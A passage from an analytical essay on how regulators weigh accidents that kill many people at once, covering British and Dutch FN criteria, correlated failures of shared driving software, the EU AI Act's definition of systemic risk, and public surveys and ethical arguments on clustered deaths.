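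HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums. Driving software is even less like those installations. The criterion also applies to each site separately, so if a country had 1,000 sites that each just met it, an accident of this size would happen somewhere about every five years. Applying the same figure to a country's only driving program would set a much stricter standard for the country as a whole. If the only evidence were a clean record, proving that the program met the standard would take about 15,000 years.

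A single point limits how often accidents of one size may happen. To show how much extra weight it gives to larger accidents, a regulator has to draw a line through that point, which sets limits for other sizes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, assumed a line on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which gives no extra weight to scale. On the Dutch line for industrial sites, such an accident must be 100 times rarer, according to TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards*.

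| Accident kills at least | Line through the British point | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 50 people | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

Dutch authorities use their line as a reference and can allow a site that exceeds it if they give reasons.

The textbook also describes a Dutch proposal that accounts for correlation. The average number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations must stay below a limit, which is 100 nationally for a risk like driving. Five million cars, each with a one in 100,000 chance of killing somebody in a year, would cause an average of 50 deaths. Adding three standard deviations gives about 71 if the deaths are independent, which is within the limit, but about 4,800 with a correlation of only 0.01, which is far above it.

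HSE's position on giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people has varied. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that judgements about the cost of precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In the withdrawn guidance, however, HSE preferred to compare the expected number of deaths, because researchers had questioned weighting accidents by scale.

Using FN lines to make decisions can also produce inconsistent choices, an objection that Evans helped to make in the 1990s and that Evans and Høj (2023) revisit in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. For example, suppose one design for a plant would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years and another would kill 500 once in 40,000 years. Both exceed the line through the British point. But if the company tossed a coin to choose between them, the combined frequencies before the toss would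 be about one in 7,300 years for 50 or more deaths and one in 80,000 years for 500, both below the line. A rule that rejects both designs would therefore accept a coin toss between them. Comparing the average harm of each design avoids this problem, even if the measure of harm gives large accidents extra weight.

Limits on each person's own risk can't replace FN curves, since a person's risk of dying is the same whether they would die alone or with 100 others. Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often confuse the two kinds of limit.

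### Shared failures in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" in a way that covers shared failures only in part. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the products built on a model. The market effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to, for example, health or safety. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

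*Recital 110* of the European Union's AI Act includes major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among systemic risks, and states that systemic risk increases with a model's reach. If hospitals, banks and emergency lines all used one leading model, an error that disrupted them together would seem to fit this description.

But Hacker and colleagues read the word "specific" to mean that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Under that reading, an older model with far more users could cause the same disruption and fall outside the definition. They contrast this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. The number of users seems the better test for shared failures.

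A program built only to drive cars or detect alcohol isn't a general-purpose model, so these duties would not apply to it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps providers comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the systems that companies build from them. The risks it specifies are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers can add other risks, but the list doesn't include an ordinary bug that reaches every customer at once.

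### What people say they would accept

Many people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept a stated rate of traffic risk, either from self-driving cars or from cars with human drivers. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of people accepted and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths as much as they have reduced serious crashes, they would meet the first standard but not the second.

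Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found similarly high safety demands for self-driving cars in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021 as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They attribute them partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A woman who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver sees no gain in a car that also crashes half as often. These surveys asked about rates of harm, so they don't show that people object to deaths happening together.

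The evidence on clustered deaths gives little support to the idea that people mind deaths more simply because many die at once. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports a survey in which people valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50 per cent more than preventing a road death. They did so because of the setting, including passengers' lack of control, and apparently not because many could die in one accident. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* likewise notes that people fear some causes of death much more than others. A regulator could mistake this dread for an aversion to large accidents, because the causes that people fear often kill many at once.

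Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that the number of deaths poorly predicts how society reacts. People also treat an accident as a sign of how well anyone understands and controls the technology. A small accident with an unfamiliar machine may cause much more alarm than a train crash that kills many people.

The driverless taxi company Cruise had an accident of the second kind. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. She survived, but California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service a year later. A fleet-wide failure could provoke an even stronger reaction, because each car's failure would be evidence about all the others.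 None of these surveys asked about such a failure, so any prediction of the public's response is largely a guess.

### Are deaths worse when they happen together?

The case for counting deaths equally is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with 999 others, and so does their family. Someone choosing a system only for their own safety would pick the one that gave them the lowest chance of dying, regardless of how many others would die with them. Giving extra weight to deaths that happen together means accepting more deaths in total, and the additional victims could reasonably object that their lives counted for less.

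One argument for giving large losses extra weight is that they damage institutions. A large loss can overwhelm hospitals, leave a town without most of its nurses, or bankrupt an insurer that other people depend on. This is a good reason to worry about losses that happen together, but an analyst can still value every death equally by counting the patients who die because the hospital is full, along with the other damage. Adding a general weight for scale as well may count the same harm twice.

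Another reply is that people may not have chosen the risk they face. HSE's limit for the risk of death imposed on members of the public is one in 10,000 a year, a tenth of its limit for workers. On the Dutch textbook's scale, the acceptable risk is 10,000 times higher for mountain climbers than for people living near a factory. But lack of choice is separate from clustering. A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver had no choice either, and such deaths are usually scattered. This reply applies to a shared system mainly when people can't avoid the system, for example because every new car has the same program.

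Concern for fairness can favour policies that risk many deaths at once. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that spreading risk equally can conflict with avoiding catastrophe. Suppose one policy would certainly kill a particular one of two people and spare the other. A fairer policy gives each an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The average is still one death, but there is a one in four chance that both die. Someone who judges policies only by the number of deaths can't prefer the second policy for its fairness and also prefer to avoid the larger loss. They could avoid the conflict by valuing fairness separately, or by tossing one coin to decide which person dies.

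A loss is hardest to weigh when a group can't recover from it. A language can survive if its last thousand speakers die over a century and teach their children, but not if they all die in a day. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because it would also end the human future. A failure of driving software would be far less severe. When a group can't recover, the extra harm is again something other than the deaths themselves, but it is much harder to quantify than the harm from a full hospital.

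HSE says that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this could mean rejecting a program that prevents 10,000 deaths a year because of a disaster expected once in a million years. Over that time, the program would prevent ten billion deaths, more than the number of people now alive.
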